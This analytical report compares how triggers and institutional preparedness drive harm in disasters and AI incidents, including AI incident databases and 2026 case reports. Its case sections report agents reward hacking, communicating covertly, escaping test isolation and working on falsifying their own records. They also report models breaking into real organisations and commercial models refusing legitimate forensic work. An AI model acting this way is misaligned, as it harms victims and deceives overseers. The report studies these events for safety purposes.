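Silicon Valley Bank had the staff and tools to detect a serious risk, but it did not change what it did after detecting one. Its risk department ran a test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run on its deposits destroyed it.

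For AI, Kroll and colleagues give one well-documented case of poor risk perception. A model that allocated extra health care used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same condition, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Much of the rest of the AI column describes common practices that have not yet led to an investigated accident. The list also draws only on disasters and does not count the rushed or secretive organisations that avoided them, so it cannot show how much each failure raises the risk.

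They say that the CrowdStrike outage stopped a large fraction of the world's computers, but Microsoft's estimate was under 1 per cent. They also discuss it as a case where the behaviour of components could not explain the failure of the system, although CrowdStrike found clear defects in individual components, including the validator.

Kroll and colleagues' most concrete remedy is the "error budget", which comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running agree with management in advance on how much downtime the company will accept. Once a product has used up that budget, new features have to wait. Managers can overrule this, but the process is deliberately awkward. Engineers therefore have authority before a dispute starts, which an internal critic without power does not. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the rest of the team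 saw the dissent as an exercise.

### Cascades

In a cascade, one failure causes others, which cause more. The cascade's final size can depend more on the state of the network than on the first failure or the quality of the emergency plans.

A simple model shows why. If each failed component causes R further failures on average, and R is below 1, the expected total is

total failures = initial failures ÷ (1 − R)

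With R = 0.5, one initial failure leads to 2 in total. With R = 0.9 it leads to 10, and with R = 0.95 to 20. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore does as much harm as doubling the number of initial failures. When R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, and a single failure has some chance of spreading until there are no components left to fail.

Outcomes also vary widely for the same trigger, and the trigger's size explains none of this variation. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with R = 0.9, there is a 41 per cent chance that nothing else fails, although the average total is 10.

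In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. An alarm program at the local utility had failed without the operators noticing, so they did not reduce the load in time. Electricity moved to other lines, which overloaded and switched off too, and about 50 million people lost power. Branches often touch power lines, and on a day with more spare capacity the contact would have caused a local fault at most.

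In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts studied a more realistic model, in which a component fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours has failed. Dense connections can make such a network more stable, because one failed neighbour among many has little influence. But the rare cascade that still starts can reach almost every component, so a long period without one is poor evidence that the network is safe.

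The state of the network is partly a matter of preparedness, because organisations can decide in advance to pay for spare capacity and for switches that isolate a faulty section, both of which lower R. But in a power grid or a financial system, no single organisation controls R or can even measure it well. Each company may have prepared sensibly for its own failures while the connections between companies grew more dangerous.

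In the CrowdStrike outage, the computers that crashed had all received the same faulty file directly from CrowdStrike. None of them crashed another, so the outage was mostly not a cascade. A cascade did follow in airline schedules, where each cancelled flight left an aircraft and a crew in the wrong city for their next flight. Staged releases limit the damage when one supplier sends a fault to everybody, but airlines also need slack in their timetables to limit the knock-on effects.

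### Scoring near misses by the protection that remained

Since 1979, the American nuclear regulator has ranked events at nuclear plants by the probability that they would have damaged the core, as described in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The ranking measures how much protection was left when an event did not end in disaster. For an event such as a loss of external power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that the event has occurred. They use a model of the plant that includes its safeguards and the chance of each one failing.

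Suppose a nuclear plant loses external power. Core damage then requires both emergency generators to fail, each with probability 0.05, and the staff to fail to restore power in time, with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator was already out of service, it is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Both events have the same trigger and may end without damage, but core damage is 20 times as likely in the second.

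The programme also scores periods when a safeguard was missing and no trigger occurred. Suppose the generator in the example was out of service for 92 days and the plant loses external power once in 30 years on average. The chance of losing power during those days is about 0.0084. Multiplying this by the increase in the conditional probability, 0.00475, gives an added probability of core damage of about 40 in a million. The NRC counts such a condition as a precursor if the added probability is at least one in a million. Its precursors for 2024 include faults in emergency generators at the Susquehanna, North Anna and FitzPatrick plants.

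This method separates the two sides of the question better than a record of harm does. The frequency of the event describes the trigger, and the conditional probability describes the remaining protection. But if the model leaves out a common cause of failures, the score will be far too low, and Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying small probabilities can create a false sense of control. Nuclear analysts also have decades of data on how often generators and valves fail.

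### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event ended tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by asking people to read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told of a particular outcome judged it more likely than those he told nothing, even when he asked them to ignore what he had told them.

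The severity of the harm also affects how experts judge the people involved. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a set of medical cases, and changed only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of "appropriate" care fell by about 30 percentage points when the injury was permanent. An investigator may similarly judge preparation to be worse after a disaster than after a near miss with the same causes, which would exaggerate the link between poor preparation and harm.

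Investigators also look for missing safeguards and almost always find some, because every accident got past the existing ones and there is always another that would have stopped it. CrowdStrike sent out these files quickly so that customers could detect new methods of attack. The staged rollout that looked like an obvious precaution after the July 2024 crash could have left most customers without that protection for several hours. The delay was probably worth accepting, since the first stage could have been short, but a fair judgement has to consider the lost protection, which an investigation of the crash alone would not reveal.

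Comparing accidents with uneventful cases would help explain why accidents happen. Suppose investigators find ignored warnings in 18 of 20 accidents. That finding would do little to explain the accidents if 17 of 20 similar plants without an accident had also ignored warnings, but a great deal if only 4 had. The nine earlier stuck valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants are valuable because they show that the same trigger usually ended without a meltdown. Most accident reports contain no such count.

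## What AI incident databases can show

AI incident databases are hard to use for testing how much institutions' preparedness affects harm, even though they hold hundreds or thousands of cases to compare and a single accident report covers only one. Their entries come mostly from news stories, and journalists rarely record the information such a test needs.

### How the databases collect incidents

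A non-profit project launched the AI Incident Database (AIID) in November 2020. Its editors review submitted reports, most of them from the press, and group those about the same event under one incident number. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 Discord users counts as one incident, as does a delivery robot's collision with a bus shelter in Chicago.

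Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 for 2024. These figures still change because editors keep adding older cases.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of editors to search the news in many languages and label each event as an incident or a hazard. The OECD listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, and about 19,600 in a later version of the page. The monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID has for all of 2025.

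The software applies its labels loosely. It once classed a discussion of how criminals or spies might misuse AI as a hazard, though nothing had happened yet, so the number of hazards is not a count of near misses. It also classed an anonymous, unverified account of job losses as an incident.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AIID. It uses a large language model (LLM) to sort each incident by cause and type of risk and to grade the harm. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of classified incidents as 1,600.

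### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the AIID to study how AI systems cause harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined. Because those incidents were not a random sample, she then checked the scheme on 200 randomly selected ones.

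| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | "Nudify" apps make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | Users do harm that the developer did not intend | Users of the forum 4chan imitated celebrities' voices in hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Users worded prompts so that ChatGPT gave instructions for crimes |
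| AI failure | The system makes errors or gives biased results | Software in Arkansas miscalculated home care for over 19% of a programme's beneficiaries |
| Failure of human oversight | People do not notice or overrule a bad output | Reviewers accepted false accusations of cheating in an English test |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in an unsuitable setting | A gunshot detector in Chicago drew police away from emergency calls |

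AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 randomly selected incidents, more than any other mechanism. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse because too little was known about the system involved.

Counting AI failures and oversight failures cannot show whether the trigger or preparedness mattered more, because the same incident can involve both. In the English test case, the testing company's voice recognition software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. The software was badly wrong and the reviewers failed to stop it, but either could have prevented the harm by working properly.

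Hoffmann may also have classed some incidents as AI failures alone because there were no reviewers, or because the news reports did not mention them.

### Capability as a measure of trigger size

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that how people design, test and govern a system matters more. Many of her examples involve simple, single-purpose software. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it and analysed scores for more than 18,000 people.

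The examples show that weak systems can do serious and continuing harm, but they don't establish a weak correlation, because Hoffmann reports no correlation coefficient and the AIID has no consistent measure of each system's capability. Simple scoring programs have also been in use longer than general-purpose models, so they have had more opportunities to appear in the database.

Still, capability is a poor measure of trigger size across different kinds of AI systems. For a program like COMPAS, a better measure is the number of wrong scores it produces, which depends on its error rate and how many people it scores. Capability may be more useful for comparing general-purpose models that criminals could misuse, since a more capable model can help with more tasks. Past incidents also provide little evidence about harms that only future, more capable models could cause.

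### Who grades the severity

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades the severity of harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). At the time of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, assigned the grades. No person routinely checks them.

For that update, MIT asked two experts to grade ten incidents independently, using the same instructions as the model. It measured their agreement with a score that penalises large differences more than small ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, which is usually described as "fair".

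Several language models did at least as well, but this is a low bar. MIT also compared the models with grades the two experts had agreed on after discussion, but compared the experts with each other using their initial grades. Agreed grades are probably less erratic than one person's first opinion, and so easier to match. Ten incidents are also too few for a precise result. MIT plans a larger trial and will regrade the whole database with an improved method.

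Unreliable harm grades make real relationships look weaker than they are. If researchers could measure trigger size perfectly and its true correlation with harm was 0.6, harm grades with a reliability of 0.31 would lower the observed correlation to about 0.6 × √0.31, or 0.33. Language models also tend to use only a narrow part of the grading scale, which would make severe and mild incidents look more alike than they are.

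The distribution of grades partly reflects what can become a news story. According to MIT, only one incident has a grade above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. This is weak evidence that AI does little environmental damage, because the effects of its energy use build up gradually and rarely appear as a separate event. For toxic and malicious content, the number of "negligible" grades has fallen each year over the past seven years. The content may have become more harmful, or journalists may have stopped reporting mild cases.

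About half of incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices. Between 2021 and 2025, the share involving fraud rose, while the share that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Malfunctions would make up a smaller share if fraud cases multiplied and the number of malfunctions stayed the same, so the fall does not show that AI systems have become more reliable.

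### The records a test would need

To compare the effects of the trigger and preparedness, researchers would need to record several things separately for each event. The middle column of the table combines the fields from all three databases.

| What a test needs | Nearest thing in the databases | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | The system's task and level of autonomy | Error rate, permissions, number of agents or decisions |
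| Safeguards in place | Possible causes, as listed by a language model | Which safeguards existed, and which of them worked |
| Time to detection | Time from the incident to the first news report | When the organisation itself noticed |
| Response | A category for responses by those involved | Who acted, when, and how much harm they averted |
| Harm | Type of harm and a severity grade | Comparable figures for people affected and money lost |
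| Near misses | Some individual cases | A systematic count |
| Number of uses | Incidents as a share of all AI news | How often people used the system without an incident |

The AI Incident Database publishes the time to the first report, which can be a misleading substitute for the time to detection. A company might notice a fault within minutes and fix it, but the press might not hear of it until a year later. Another company might first learn of its fault from a news report.

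A useful record of the incident in Arkansas's home care programme would include the number of people affected, the hours of care they lost, the dates of the first complaint and of the correction, and whether anyone compared the new allocations with the old ones. Hoffmann reports that many people's hours fell sharply although their needs had not changed, and that neither the state agency nor its supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. This suggests that a better complaints procedure would have reduced the harm, but it does not show by how much.

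Without near misses and counts of use, an incident database can make an effective safeguard look useless, even when the harm is clear. The AIID has at least eleven incidents in which police arrested the wrong person after a faulty facial recognition match. Suppose that forces that require other evidence before an arrest made six of these arrests in 60,000 searches, and forces without that rule made five in 5,000. The rate would be one wrongful arrest per 10,000 searches with the rule and one per 1,000 without it, but the rule would look useless from the number of arrests alone. The database contains neither the number of searches nor the false matches that officers rejected.

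### Which incidents reach the databases

The AIID depends on journalists, who prefer striking events and subjects already in the news. Hoffmann expects it to understate integration harm, which is less spectacular than misuse. Harms that build up slowly, such as those to students who rely too much on AI, may never enter it. Stanford HAI adds that the AIID is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

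Its editors have tried to correct this, which changes the count in other ways. One editor, Atherton, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Those 148 incidents also include a wrongful arrest from June 2021, so the date an incident was added doesn't show when it happened.

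Selective reporting can also distort the comparison between trigger and preparedness. Suppose that, across 100 events, trigger size and harm are unrelated, with 25 events in each of the four combinations of large or small trigger and large or small harm. Journalists report an event if the trigger or the harm is large, so they omit only the 25 events where both are small. In the resulting database, all the small triggers did great harm but only half of the large ones did. A researcher could conclude that small triggers are more dangerous, or that weak defences explain nearly all the harm, even though the pattern comes entirely from which events were reported.

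Good preparation can also keep an event out of the record. If a company catches a fault before it harms anyone, the press will probably never hear of it. The disaster database EM-DAT has the same gap. But an organisation that monitors its systems well and publishes what it finds will have more recorded incidents than one that does neither.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded incidents is a product of four factors:

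recorded incidents = uses × trigger events per use × share that gets past the safeguards × share that enters the database

A 55 per cent rise in the count could come from any of these factors. If people used AI twice as much, trigger events per use rose by 30 per cent and the share that got past safeguards fell by 40 per cent, the count would rise by 56 per cent (2 × 1.3 × 0.6 = 1.56) even though preparedness had improved. The count would also rise by 55 per cent if editors found 55 per cent more of the incidents and nothing else changed. The formula also omits the size of each trigger, so a higher count would not show that triggers had become more severe.

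The press often treats the number of reported incidents as a sign of growing danger. Booth (2026), in TIME, cited the increase in AIID reports after writing that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. Yet the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share corrects only crudely for the growing use of AI, because the number of articles about AI also depends on stock prices, product launches and fashion.

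A survey of companies by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey does not depend on press reports. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 per cent of organisations reported at least one AI incident, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Companies can report only the incidents they know about, and the survey left out China.

### Better reporting systems

Wei and Heim (2026) argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that AI incident databases often lack the information needed to learn from failures, partly because companies and governments contribute little. They looked for better methods in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and dams. Eight of the nine have official or other reporting systems besides independent databases.

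Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices: whether its purpose is learning or accountability; who sends and receives the reports; whether the reports concern safety, rights or security; whether they cover hazards and near misses or only events that caused harm; whether reporting is compulsory; who knows the reporter's identity; and what the recipient does with the report.

People are less likely to voluntarily admit a mistake to an agency that can fine them, so a single reporting system can seldom serve both learning and accountability well. In American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, therefore runs a voluntary system that protects the reporter's identity. A similar system for AI could collect near misses that companies now keep to themselves, and a separate compulsory system could cover serious harm.

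Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the American authorities receive reports of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. If that share stays about the same, a large rise in reports means that collisions have risen. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI incidents.

By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. These rules could bring in information that journalists cannot obtain from companies. But a rule that covers only serious incidents would leave out the faults that good safeguards contained, and researchers need those cases to estimate what the safeguards achieved. Wei and Heim's framework does not cover the detailed contents of a report. To compare the effects of trigger severity and institutional preparedness, researchers would need reports that describe the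 safeguards and give the times of detection and response. Companies would also have to disclose how much people use their systems.

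## Case reports of AI incidents

Public reports on five incidents supply most of the details that the databases leave out, including who noticed the problem and when. Four of the incidents happened in 2026 and involved AI agents. The fifth, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involved a much simpler program that the tax authority began using in 2013.

| Case | Trigger | Safeguards | Detection | Response | Known harm |
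|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company during a test | Product safeguards off, isolation failed, staff let tests continue after alerts | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Hugging Face removed the agents, OpenAI later shut down the main model | Agents read five customer datasets, internal code and credentials |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic models attacked real systems during tests | Product safeguards off, test computers online by mistake | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and contacted the victims | Models took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data |
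| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent entered a government website | Access controls failed | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September | The agent read non-public files |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | An AI agent produced malicious code | Human review worked | A maintainer, before accepting the code | The maintainer rejected it | None known |
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | A risk model selected families for checks | Officials and courts did not correct the errors | Families, lawyers, journalists and the Ombudsman, over several years | The state compensated families | Tens of thousands of families had to repay money they did not owe |

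### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and left out the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full ability. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had no part in the tests.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a shared software service, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and gained administrator-level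 access to parts of the company's systems.

Faulty tasks probably started much of this. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent.

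In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. Many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

OpenAI's report shows that its staff had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
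| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8–9 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages and a new route to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
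| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early alerts as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's monitoring raised these alerts two weeks and six days before the attack, so the weakness was in how people responded. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Hindsight makes the alerts look clearer than they were, but administrator-level control of an internal service was a serious finding even before the attack.

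The trigger was also unusually hard to contain. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found new ones within two days of the restart. The same fix might have held against a less capable or less persistent system.

Hugging Face did better at detection. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected the signs of an intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack happened on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response could have been faster.

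Safeguards on other companies' commercial AI models slowed Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The models refused much of the work because the records contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to an openly available Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

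Schneier (2026) notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials, and used four accounts on other services. Neither company has published what the clean-up cost, so the financial harm is unknown. METR's report cannot establish how bad the damage was because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the breach and the effectiveness of the safeguards.

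### Three organisations breached during Anthropic's tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, a rate that cannot be calculated from the incident databases.

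Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the computers were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The models therefore did not have to break out of the environment. They entered the organisations' systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

The incidents involved three models:

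- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 computers ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
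- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but notes that it was not a controlled comparison.

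Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. This explanation fits the research model best and Opus 4.7 worst. It is also more comfortable for Anthropic, because a configuration is easier to correct than a model's behaviour.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the three by the time it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some AI training.

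### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

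Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct who knew what. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September. Officials saw the message the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

OpenAI reported the breach by email to a low-level public inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government received formal notice. Naming a contact on each side would have taken little effort and could have saved weeks. OpenAI also had no legal duty to report the breach, but the government now plans to create one.

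Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late disclosure but described the hack as minor. Both judgements are reasonable. The agent had finished before anyone knew about it, so an earlier email would probably not have reduced the harm. But the same procedure would have been just as slow if the agent had taken medical records.

### Malicious code that a person rejected

In the fourth case, a safeguard stopped the trigger before it did any known harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, carried out 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. During these tests, an AI agent's malicious code reached a human maintainer, a person who decides which changes a software project accepts, and the maintainer rejected it.

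Mythos 5's malicious package is a rough comparison. It went online without human approval and stayed there for about an hour, until the library's automatic security system removed it. In both cases a model produced harmful code that other people's software could have used, but a person checked the code before acceptance in only one. The two pieces of code may have differed in other ways, and one rejection does not show how reliably maintainers catch such code. A maintainer with 50 changes to review might have accepted the rejected code.

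### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority helps working parents pay for childcare through a benefit. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to officials for a manual check. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using applicants' nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no information on why an application had a high score, which made it hard for them to recognise the model's errors.

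Families' losses came from how the tax authority treated them once it suspected them, not from the risk score itself. If parents had failed to document or pay a small part of their childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Many families faced debts of tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused, often without good evidence, of intent or gross negligence. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

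People inside and outside the tax authority had warned about its conduct much earlier. In March 2017 a legal adviser at the authority wrote that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the same group, about 230 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. Some had lost their homes, and many had spent years in debt.

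It is uncertain how much of this harm the model caused. Some of the worst investigations began with suspicions about childcare agencies, not with a risk score, and officials could have demanded full repayment from families they had selected by hand. The model selected some of the families, and the law and the tax authority's practices made the consequences ruinous.

### Delays in detection and disclosure

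The table shows the delays in the three cases in which agents entered other organisations' systems. For Anthropic, it shows the earliest incident.

| Case | From event to detection by the developer | From detection to telling the victim | From event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days, by the victim |
| Anthropic's tests | 3 to 4 months | 3 days | 3 to 4 months |
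| Medicare | Up to 8 weeks | At least 4 weeks | About 14 weeks |

Of these victims, only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion without help from the developer. Its detection helped OpenAI confirm its role, because credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's review. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models might still be unknown.

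Longer delays did not coincide with greater harm in these three cases. The agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Detection by 13 July was too late to prevent this but early enough to remove the agents. Anthropic's models had taken credentials, which the victims could not replace while unaware of the theft. For several months, the victims' protection depended on nobody else obtaining the test records.

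Delay does much more damage when the losses continue. If a faulty procedure wrongly charges 100 families a month, 100 families are owed compensation if the fault is found after one month, and 4,800 if it is found after four years. In the Dutch case, the authority kept pursuing families after the earlier warnings, so acting on them in 2017 would have spared some families and shortened the ordeal of others.

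### Why the capable agents did less harm

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated by the hundreds and found previously unknown software flaws, but the known damage was limited. The Dutch model could only score application forms, yet it contributed to one of the worst known cases of harm from an automated system. The less capable system was involved in the more harmful case, but this does not mean that capability is unimportant, because the cases also differ in at least five other ways.

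The tax authority had the legal power to stop a family's benefit and collect the supposed debt, and for years the courts agreed with it. Hugging Face could cut off the agents and replace its credentials without asking permission. In Hoffmann's examples of Arkansas's home care software and the English tests over which people lost their visas, a government also acted on the output. But all these cases became known because they did serious harm, so they do not show how often simple models in government are harmless.

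Exposure explains the limited harm in the Medicare case well, because the portal held general statistics. It explains the Hugging Face case less well, because many companies use the models and software that Hugging Face hosts, so the potential exposure was large. The agents altered a private code repository there and opened a draft change, but closed it without a release. The harm stayed small because nothing harmful went out to users.

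The Dutch scandal lasted far longer than the other incidents. The tax authority used its model for years, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. But the scandal lasted that long because officials, ministers and judges did not correct it, so duration as a cause of the harm is not fully separate from how institutions responded.

**The agents' goal** probably explains much of the outcome at Hugging Face. They were trying to get a passing score, and wrecking servers would not have helped. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal group with the same access could have locked the company's data and demanded a ransom, or hidden malicious code in software that other companies use.

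The agents showed only limited restraint. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in to help the group. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the scoring program. The candidate measures of trigger size are capability, number of agents, permissions and running time. None of these covers the agents' aims, so a ransom attack by the same agents would count as equally severe.

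**Luck** may have helped as well. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, and METR does not know why. The agents had also found little that helped them fool the scoring program, so the attack might have tapered off anyway. Hugging Face cut off access the next day, so the end of these runs may have spared it about a day of more intense attack.

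The cases cannot show whether the trigger or preparedness mattered more. The four from 2026 all did little known harm, so there is little variation in harm to explain. The safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also failed in similar ways, because both companies had switched off the protections of their public products and relied on isolation that did not hold. The Dutch case did far more harm, but it also differed in technology, institution, legal setting and duration, so comparing it with the others cannot show which difference mattered.

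After the attack, OpenAI ran an experiment that comes closer to a fair test of one factor. It measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, with and without the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's public products. With them, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This result is preliminary, comes from OpenAI itself, and concerns the model's behaviour rather than harm to anybody. Comparing the two factors would also require testing models of different capability with the same instructions and software.

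## Plans for AI incidents and how they have been tested

Three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three US government agencies published advice on preventing and handling such incidents: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The advice is voluntary, but laws in the European Union and California require companies to report certain incidents. It is too early to know whether these rules reduce harm, but researchers have examined which incidents they would cover.

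### Ten voluntary practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. A recent executive order directed federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

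The table groups the ten practices by stage. Most of the examples after the first stage come from a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, readiness of staff | Give agents only the access they need, run drills |
| Detect | Monitoring, testing of the monitors | Watch agents' reasoning and network traffic, keep agents away from the logs |
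| Respond | Evidence, shutdown | Stop the affected agent automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | Checks before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | Affected parties, government, the public | Warn organisations whose systems an agent compromised |

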